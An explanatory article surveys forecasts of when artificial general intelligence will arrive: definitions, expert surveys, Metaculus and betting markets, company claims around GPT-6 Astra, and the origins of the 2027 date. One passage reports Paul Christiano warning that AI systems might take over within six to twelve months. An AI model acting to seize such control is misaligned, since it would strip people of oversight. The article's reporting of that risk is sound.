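# When the first artificial general intelligence might be built: the forecasts, the case for 2027 and the record of past predictions

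## What would count as the first AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all mental work. The name distinguishes it from narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess. According to Todd's 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, the researcher Ben Goertzel introduced the term around 2007. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, put AGI into its charter in 2018. Forecasts of its arrival now range from 2027 to the middle of the century.

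Those forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, websites that pool volunteers' predictions, betting markets, and small groups that model AI progress mathematically. They differ partly because the forecasters disagree about AI, and partly because they are predicting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, found that much of the apparent disagreement is about definitions, but that people who share a definition, an employer and a set of data can still give very different dates.

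### How to read a forecast

Forecasters call a prediction of this kind a timeline. A careful one is a spread of probabilities over many years. Suppose a forecaster believes the following (the numbers are invented):

| AGI arrives in | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 25% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 15% | 60% |
| 2035 | 20% | 80% |
| 2050 | 20% | 100% |

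The mode, the most likely year, is 2028. The median, the year in which the running total passes 50%, is 2030. The mean, which weights each year by its chance, is 2034. All three correctly summarize the same belief, and the forecaster can truthfully call 2028 the most likely year while giving AGI only a 35% chance of arriving by the end of it. If the forecaster moves the last 20% of the probability from 2050 to 2100, the mean rises to 2044 but the mode and median don't change. If the forecaster thinks AGI may never come, there is no mean, which is one good reason to quote medians.

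Real forecasts tend to have the same long tail. By June 2025, 1,645 forecasters had answered *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions. They gave a one-in-four chance of arrival by November 2025, even odds by February 2027 and a three-in-four chance by December 2029. The gap between the last two dates is more than twice as long as the gap between the first two, and 1.7% of the probability lay beyond the year 2200. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a betting-market copy of a related Metaculus question, displays the mean year rather than the median, so its figure can be years later than the Metaculus median even if the two crowds agree.

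Survey medians take more steps to calculate. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Each respondent to a timing question gave three estimates, for instance the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's estimates, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average reached 50% as the median.

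The survey gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities. Changing the format alone doubled the forecast time to a 50% chance of the survey's main milestone, from 17 years to 34. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

### The definitions in use

The survey's main milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Its other general milestone, full automation of labor, is reached when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance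 of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

The 69-year gap is hard to defend on logical grounds. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues do not know where the gap comes from, but they list some candidates:

- The HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The other question did not.
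- Before dating full automation, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking through particular jobs may have made them more cautious.
- "Occupations" may bring hands-on work to mind more readily than "tasks" does.
- Respondents may have ignored the instruction and dated adoption anyway.

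The last of these is an easy mistake to make. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text and its human authors then checked it, so this is weak evidence about how the survey's respondents read the question.) Whatever the cause, researchers from the same population gave dates a lifetime apart, in the same season, for nearly the same event. A difference of ten or fifteen years between two forecasts with different wording is therefore little evidence that the forecasters disagree.

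Surveys have not all used HLMI to mean the same thing. In an older survey it meant AI that could match a typical person in most professions, which is a much lower bar than doing every task more cheaply than people can.

Sarma and colleagues use "AGI" to mean systems that, across many fields, do "most economically valuable work" at least as well as people. OpenAI's charter has a similar but stricter definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Neither definition specifies which tasks qualify or what "most" means. Measuring work by wages paid would give a different answer from counting tasks, and if manual work is included, the date of the first AGI depends on robots as well as software.

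The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to question the same experts repeatedly. To pass LEAP's test, an AI must do better than the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. This cost limit is much more lenient than HLMI's, which requires the machine to be cheaper than the person.

Metaculus runs two questions that replace such phrases with lists of tests. Forecasters know them as the "weak" and "strong" questions, and in both a single unified system has to pass everything on the list. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* describes the weak list as tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. The system must:

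- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which means persuading human judges in conversation that it is a person;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions that turn on everyday knowledge;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
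- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The strong list is harder:

- a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges actively try to expose the machine and the participants can exchange text, images and audio;
- enough general robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions (the benchmark is a 1:8-scale Ferrari 312 T4);
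- at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams;
- at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, solved at the first attempt.

None of these tests measures paid work. Sarma and colleagues argue that any question with checkable criteria has to narrow its target, and that narrow targets are easier to hit, so the dates on such websites are probably too early. The model car requirement has the opposite effect, because a system could do every office job and still fail the strong question if it lacked a dexterous robot. In late October 2026, the median forecasts for the two questions were September 2027 and November 2030.

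The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, mostly avoids the word AGI and instead dates a sequence of three milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an AI so good at research that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without any AI. The third is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

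Only Top-Expert-Dominating AI is close to what most people mean by AGI. A Superhuman AI Researcher might be very bad at law or at running a shop. Forecasters care about it because it could build its successors, but readers can easily mistake its predicted date for that of AGI.

A single system can also meet some definitions and not others. Suppose a company builds a system that does every kind of office work better than the best specialists, at three times their cost, and tells nobody. The system would count as Top-Expert-Dominating AI and pass LEAP's test. It would not count as HLMI, both because it costs too much and because it does no physical work. Neither Metaculus question could resolve, because both require a system to be "devised, tested, and publicly announced".

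### Built, announced, released, felt in the economy

A laboratory could have an AGI for months before announcing it. It could also announce the AGI without releasing it, for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. Once on sale, the AGI could take years to show up in figures for productivity or employment. Sarma and colleagues point out that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its effects. Forecasts of "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" can therefore both be right.

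The length of the last gap is uncertain. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and a sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming similar delays for AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, divides the sequence further, counting separately the time until humans are effectively out of the loop in AI research and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

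| Milestone | Physical work included? | What the date refers to |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Yes, as worded | Machines could do it |
| Full automation of labor | Yes, as worded | Machines could do it |
| "Most economically valuable work" | Unclear | A system exists |
| LEAP's test | No | A system exists, at a tolerable price |
| "Weak" question | No | Public announcement, after testing |
| "Strong" question | Yes, a model car | Public announcement, after testing |
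| Automated Coder | No | A system exists inside an AI company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | No | A system exists inside an AI company |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | No | A system exists, perhaps only inside a company |
| Transformative AI | Not specified | The economy or society changes |

The survey's dates are for when milestones become feasible, which can be slightly before anyone reaches them. For individual tasks, the survey defined "feasible" as meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could implement the task in under a year if it chose to. If respondents applied that definition to HLMI, the 2047 date could fall before anyone had built the system, though a year is small compared with the other uncertainties.

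Transformative AI, in the last row, is the writer Holden Karnofsky's term for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It is the only entry whose date depends on economic or social effects, and no entry's date depends on when a system is released. Forecasts of the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher would be hard for outsiders to check, because most of the evidence that either had arrived would be inside the company that built it.

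Declaring AGI used to have legal consequences as well. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) traces changes in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer. Under the October 2025 version, OpenAI could declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to confirm it. Confirmation would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which was otherwise due to expire in 2030. In April 2026 the companies replaced these triggers with fixed dates, so the revenue share no longer depended on AGI when two technology executives said in September 2026 that it had arrived.

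### The claim that AGI is already here

The academics Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made the most careful version of the claim in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* that answered yes. As Johnson describes their argument for the University of California, they begin by removing requirements that no individual person meets, such as perfection or mastery of every field. They also argue that general intelligence does not require a body, a brain-like design or superhuman ability.

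The remaining criterion is competence across many domains, with real depth in each, which people already judge in one another from behaviour. Chen and colleagues arrange the evidence in three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy, where judges in a 2025 Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discoveries, which very few humans make. Language models had reached the first two tiers by the start of 2026, so Chen and colleagues argue that anyone who considers an ordinary person generally intelligent should say the same of the models.

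Todd disagrees, mainly about which humans AI should be compared with. Employers hire a specialist for each job rather than someone at random, and most definitions of AGI use skilled people as the standard. "Levels of AGI", a framework from Google DeepMind, reserves "competent AGI" for systems that match the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it rated the models of the time one level lower, as "emerging". Todd, writing when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was current, listed things that models still did worse than almost anyone. They could not manage a project lasting more than a couple of days, resist a scammer, or learn from experience for longer than about a week.

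The argument moved from journals to company launches when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed his audience to "the AGI era" and said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads the "AGI era" remark as a claim about how people will look back on the period, and notes that OpenAI made no formal declaration. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* observed that this was his second such announcement of the year. Huang's post also mentioned how many Nvidia chips had gone into the model.

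Neither man gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Huang's post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

Their best evidence was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI must work out the goal and rules of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Earlier frontier models had scored around 1%. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard test setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

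Both results are genuine, but the higher one came from a model with specially arranged memory. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The article also reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test, but 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4% on one that imitates office workflows. These scores make it hard to argue that Astra met the economic definitions in September.

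The consultancy Forrester used a lower bar and reached a different verdict. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judged that Astra met the first stage of AGI, which Forrester had defined in August 2025. Setting the criteria in advance counts in the verdict's favour. But that stage requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision, which leaves out most of what "general" usually means.

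*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Marcus, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard psychological theory of human intelligence to divide this into ten abilities, each worth 10 points and assessed with tasks adapted from human cognitive tests. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI under this definition.

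GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 points for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning on new problems, 6 for hearing, 4 each for vision, working memory and accurate recall, and 3 for speed. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so its latest scores predate Astra by almost a year.

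The equal weights are open to dispute. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system that scores 90% for speed gets 9 points towards AGI even if it can retain nothing from one session to the next, and he doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects similarly that a plain average lets strong abilities hide weak ones. GPT-5 would score zero under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together instead of adding them.

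In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott argued in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that ordinary engineering would close most of the remaining gaps, but that continual learning needed a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Adam Khoja, who also co-authored the scheme, gave a 50% chance that some company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

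Such a model might still fall short of the economic definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the score to capture the general abilities of an educated adult. It leaves out the specialised know-how that employers pay for, and they say it does not directly predict automation. Todd suspects that even a score of 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities that matter are hard to test.

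## When do forecasters now expect it?

Median forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027, for the definitions of AGI that are easiest to meet, to about 2050. People who run AI companies or follow them closely tend to give the early dates, and broad panels of experts give the late ones. Almost all the forecasters who changed their dates during 2026 moved them earlier, several of them in November.

### Surveys

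The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues was still the most recent large survey of experts when Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2026. A journal published it in October 2025, when its answers were already two years old. The 1,714 respondents who estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

The 2022 survey had a median of 2060, so the date moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. Grace and colleagues checked whether the survey's methods could explain the shift. The 2023 survey covered researchers from six publication venues, up from two in 2022, but those from the added venues held similar opinions to the rest. The question format doesn't explain the shift either. Even the format that produces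 later dates put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

Forecasts for concrete tasks changed much less. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or assembling Lego from instructions, and the expected dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. Of the 18 tasks included in all three surveys, 15 had later expected dates than in the 2016 survey. Respondents had apparently become much more optimistic about the final goal than about the steps towards it, so the 13-year shift may reflect a change of mood as much as a calculation.

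Grace and colleagues also estimated the timeline indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their field had covered since they joined it and projecting the remainder at the same speed. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 when they asked about HLMI directly. The projection does not account for acceleration, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

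Survey dates have not moved steadily in one direction over the longer run. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), which surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, found an overall median of 2040, seven years earlier than the 2023 figure. The survey used the older, easier definition of HLMI, which may explain some or all of the difference.

The most recent expert figures come from the LEAP panel, which answered its eighth set of questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. Panellists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this would happen, panellists then estimated when, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 (the headline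 date) and 75% by 2065.

Without the assumption, the dates are later. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and more than 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions may not match any one person's view.) The question also adds two requirements to LEAP's test of ability and cost. The system must be commercially available, which excludes an AGI that a company keeps to itself, and most of the panel must accept that it passes.

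LEAP also includes superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about world events. Their median was 2047, on the same condition and with the same 80% chance. They also expected faster progress in software than the experts did, predicting that AI would complete eight-hour programming tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts predicted 2030.

The panel had not forecast a date for AGI before, so its answer can't be compared with an earlier one. Nine months earlier, it had answered one of the other questions, which asked how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Electricity is an 8 on this scale and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

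A smaller survey produced a far earlier date than the 2023 survey for almost the same milestone. Around the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and nine in ten by 2040, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI quotes a definition close to that of Grace and colleagues and reads it as including robotics. The organisers' own summary, in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, describes the milestone as AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, which leaves robotics out. Respondents may also have been unsure whether robotics counted.

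### Crowds and betting markets

The latest Metaculus medians are September 2027 for the "weak" question and November 2030 for the "strong" one, but both have wide ranges. Forecasters gave the strong milestone a one-in-four chance of arriving before late March 2028 and the same chance of arriving after October 2036.

The strong date has moved a long way in both directions. In 2020, the median was 50 years away. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, found that the median later rose by two years over the year to February 2026, reaching 2033. It was still December 2032 around June, but has since moved about two years earlier, to November 2030.

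The crowd's forecast date for the weak milestone has hardly moved. In June 2025 the crowd expected the milestone in February 2027, in October 2025 on 17 October 2027, and about a year later in September 2027. The time remaining has roughly halved over that period.

The Metaculus medians are not always consistent with one another. On a third question, the median forecast is that the first superintelligent AI will arrive 28 months after weak AGI. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before Metaculus's median date for strong AGI. Adding medians gives only an approximate date, and only 357 people answered the third question, compared with about 1,900 for the strong AGI one. The strong AGI date may also be later because that question requires a robot that can assemble a model car.

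Traders on real-money markets mostly bet on announcements of AGI rather than on AGI itself. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a market offered through a cryptocurrency wallet, pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, whether or not the system deserves the name. In about April 2026, traders there put the chance at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Towards the end of 2025, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of making the announcement in 2026, according to the technology news site The Information. On Manifold, where people bet play money on AGI itself, traders at that time gave it an even chance of arriving by 2036.

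Announcements are an awkward measure of AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a reporter asked Greg Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, and he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A trader could lose money on that answer despite being right about the technology. Long contracts may also tie up a buyer's money until the end of 2029, which can hold the price below the odds that traders believe.

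### Company leaders and other individuals

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has shortened his forecast. For a long time he said that AGI was at least five to ten years away, according to QbitAI's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026). According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), in April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take one, and in October he told *The Wall Street Journal* two to three, the same article reports. The June range ran from 2029 to 2031 and the October range from late 2028 to late 2029, so the end of his range moved 20 months earlier in four months.

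Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He has proposed a test for it, which Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, calls the Einstein Test. QbitAI describes it as giving an AI only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and requiring it to work out, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905. This is a demanding standard, and many systems that could do every office job would not meet it.

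OpenAI's leaders gave three different messages in about a week. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said on a podcast at the start of September that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and "an irrelevant marketing term", according to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026). Hermes is apparently an automated blog, so the quotations may be inaccurate. Brockman's "AGI era" remark followed within days. On 6 September, 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives considered the company 80% of the way to AGI and expected to have an AGI system for internal use by the end of 2026. Only this last message is a checkable forecast, though outsiders might find it hard to check.

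Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, moved his date later during 2025, and so did other forecasters. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, collects repeated forecasts from well-known researchers. Their milestones were all close to the point when AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. From 2023 to early 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, most of those who changed their dates moved them later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

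The FutureSearch article concludes from this that someone who expects to hold an earlier date in six months should adopt it now, because a good forecast already includes whatever the forecaster can foresee. A long run of changes in the same direction is a sign that forecasters are adjusting too slowly. The reversal in 2025 makes this advice harder to follow, since anyone who had simply extended the earlier trend would have moved their date the wrong way.

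The changes in November 2026 followed a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on how quickly AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz gathered the reactions. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, predicted very rapid progress very soon, said AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028.

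Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He agrees with the direction of the November changes but thinks people should have made many of them months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying publicly. He also worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

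Christiano was describing how soon a disaster could happen, not the date by which he thinks it more likely than not, so it would be a mistake to quote him as forecasting AGI in 2027. Many of these people were also reacting to the same report, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than if each had reached an early date from separate information.

The table puts the main forecasts together. Unless it states otherwise, the range covers the middle half of the probability.

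| Source | Milestone | When forecast | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | HLMI | October 2023 | 2047 | 10% chance by 2027 |
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | Full automation of labor | October 2023 | 2116 | 10% chance by 2037 |
| AI Digest volunteers, via Epoch AI | HLMI | About January 2025 | 2030 | 90% of respondents expected it by 2040 |
| Manifold, via The Information | AGI | Late 2025 | 2036 | Not given |
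| Traders, via Solflare | OpenAI announces AGI | About April 2026 | After 2029 | 15% before 2027, 44% before 2030 |
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Most panellists agree AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | 2039–2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Most panellists agree AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | Not given |
| Metaculus | "Weak" AGI | Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 – November 2029 |
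| Metaculus | "Strong" AGI | Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 – October 2036 |
| OpenAI executives, via 钛媒体 | Internal AGI system | September 2026 | None given | By the end of 2026 |
| Hassabis, via 澎湃新闻 | All human cognitive abilities | October 2026 | None given | Two to three years |
| Sentinel, via Croxton | Superhuman AI | November 2026 | About 2028 | Not given |
| Patel, via Mowshowitz | Superintelligence | November 2026 | None given | By 2030 |

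### Why the dates differ

Different definitions explain some of the largest gaps between forecasts, such as the three years between the two Metaculus dates. Mowshowitz's odds for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 also don't contradict LEAP's date of 2050. An AI could take over research inside one company long before anyone sold a system that beat specialists in every office occupation, and even longer before a panel agreed that it had.

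Forecasters disagree widely even when they answer nearly the same question. AI Digest's volunteers and the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues both estimated when HLMI would arrive, and their medians are 17 years apart. Two groups with excellent forecasting records also disagreed about when AI would meet the strong Metaculus definition. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters gave this a 25% chance of happening by about 2048 when they answered in 2022. A year later, Samotsvety gave it about a 28% chance by 2030.

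This is partly because some of the answers are old. The 33 superforecasters gave theirs before ChatGPT was released, and Samotsvety's own forecasts moved considerably earlier between 2022 and 2023. The researchers in the large survey moved their forecasts 13 years earlier over a similar period, and 80,000 Hours expects they would have given still earlier dates by 2025.

But LEAP suggests that fresh answers would not settle the matter. Its experts gave a later year than the large survey did, even though they answered two and a half years after it. Their test should also be easier to pass than HLMI, since it leaves out physical work and is more lenient about cost. Requiring the panel to agree must add some delay, though it would be surprising if it added decades. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, so the researchers from 2023 might have changed their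 forecasts more than LEAP's figures suggest. Nobody can tell without asking them again. LEAP's experts also answered before both Astra and the METR report.

The forecasts may also depend on who makes them. AI Digest's volunteers came from the audience of a newsletter about AI progress, and among the 73% with some professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus also attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. Such people may know more, or they may have become interested because they already expected AGI soon. General superforecasters are good at predicting elections and wars over the next year or two, but that skill may not help much with an unprecedented technology decades ahead. The 2022 group of superforecasters also made predictions about the growth of computing power that had already failed. In the 2016, 2022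 and 2023 rounds of the large survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America.

Company leaders are worth listening to because they have seen models that the public has not. But they also need to raise money, and people who believe in AGI are more likely to found companies to build it. 80,000 Hours weighs these points and concludes that the leaders have been too optimistic but also among the most accurate about recent progress. It guesses that AGI will take longer than they say, though perhaps only a few years longer.

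Financial interest cannot fully explain early dates. In 2025 Amodei moved his date later, though an earlier one would presumably have been better publicity, and Christiano is calling for a pause, which would hardly help sell AI. Access to secret models doesn't fully explain early dates either, since Sarma and colleagues found that co-workers with the same data still disagree.

LEAP's experts also disagree a great deal among themselves. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts across all questions to differences between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Nearly all of the forecasts still fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting, so disagreement among the experts alone does not explain the gap between the two groups.

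When forecasters use the same definition of AGI, much of their remaining disagreement is about what test results mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. When they compared views, Lifland's median forecast for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil argued publicly that it was several decades away. A large part of their disagreement was about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. Someone can expect AI to pass every existing test soon and still believe that AGI is far away, if they think real jobs are messier than the tests.

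Patel used to make a similar point, writing that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with early dates predicted, but useful only as fast as people with late dates predicted. Epoch AI thought that revenue might be a counterexample. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI reached $30.4 billion by the end of 2025. Even AI Digest's volunteers, whose median date for HLMI was 2030, had expected only $16 billion.

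## Where does the 2027 date come from?

Three public statements did much to link AGI with 2027: a speech by Ben Goertzel in March 2024, an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner in June 2024, and the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. All three were more cautious than headlines suggest. Goertzel gave 2027 as the early end of a range, and Aschenbrenner called it plausible. AI 2027 gave 2027 or 2028 as the most likely single year, but its median forecasts were later.

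### Goertzel and Aschenbrenner

Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET, closed a conference in Panama City on 1 March 2024. According to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*, he said it seemed "quite plausible" that human-level AGI could arrive within three to eight years, or between 2027 and 2032. He thought 2029 or 2030 most likely. He also said that he could be wrong, and that AGI might need a "quantum computer with a million qubits or something".

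The headline gave only the earliest year and paired it with superintelligence, but Goertzel expected radically superhuman AI to follow human-level AGI within a few years.

Goertzel gave three reasons for his range. The first was the futurist Ray Kurzweil's projections of exponential technological growth, which point to 2029. The second was the rapid improvement of language models, although Goertzel doesn't think these can become AGI by themselves. The third was his own project, OpenCog Hyperon, which combines language models with other kinds of AI. None of these reasons points to 2027 in particular, and the third depends on his own unfinished work.

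Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024. His summary of it begins, "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible" (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2024, events page). He reasoned that AI had advanced from a preschooler's level to a smart high-school student's in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that trends in computing power and methods implied another jump of that size by 2027.

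"Strikingly plausible" is not a probability. One reader could take it to mean 20% and another 60%.

The milestone is also ambiguous. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes a more specific version of the claim, that models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. Kannegieter's critique of the essay's assumptions, *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), takes AGI to mean technology that automates complex knowledge work generally, at or above human level. Aschenbrenner more or less treats the automated researcher as AGI, so people who quote his date for AGI may be quoting a date for something narrower.

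Anthropic went further than either man and predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but put its chance of coming true at about 6%. As of December 2026, that deadline is a few months away.

### The AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of the following few years, on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write it, as a sequel to predictions he had posted in 2021. Their colleagues were Eli Lifland, the top-ranked forecaster on RAND's forecasting platform; Thomas Larsen, who had founded a think tank on AI policy; and Romeo Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it more readable.

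The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started over. They later added a second, more hopeful ending. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how events might unfold, and on comments from more than 100 people.

A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, and Kokotajlo and colleagues call it one of many possible futures. But the claim that AGI might arrive in 2027 depends mostly on AI speeding up the research that produces better AI, not on every event in the story.

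The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that help with its own research, and each one helps build the next. *AI 2027* expresses this help as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress on its methods in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI.

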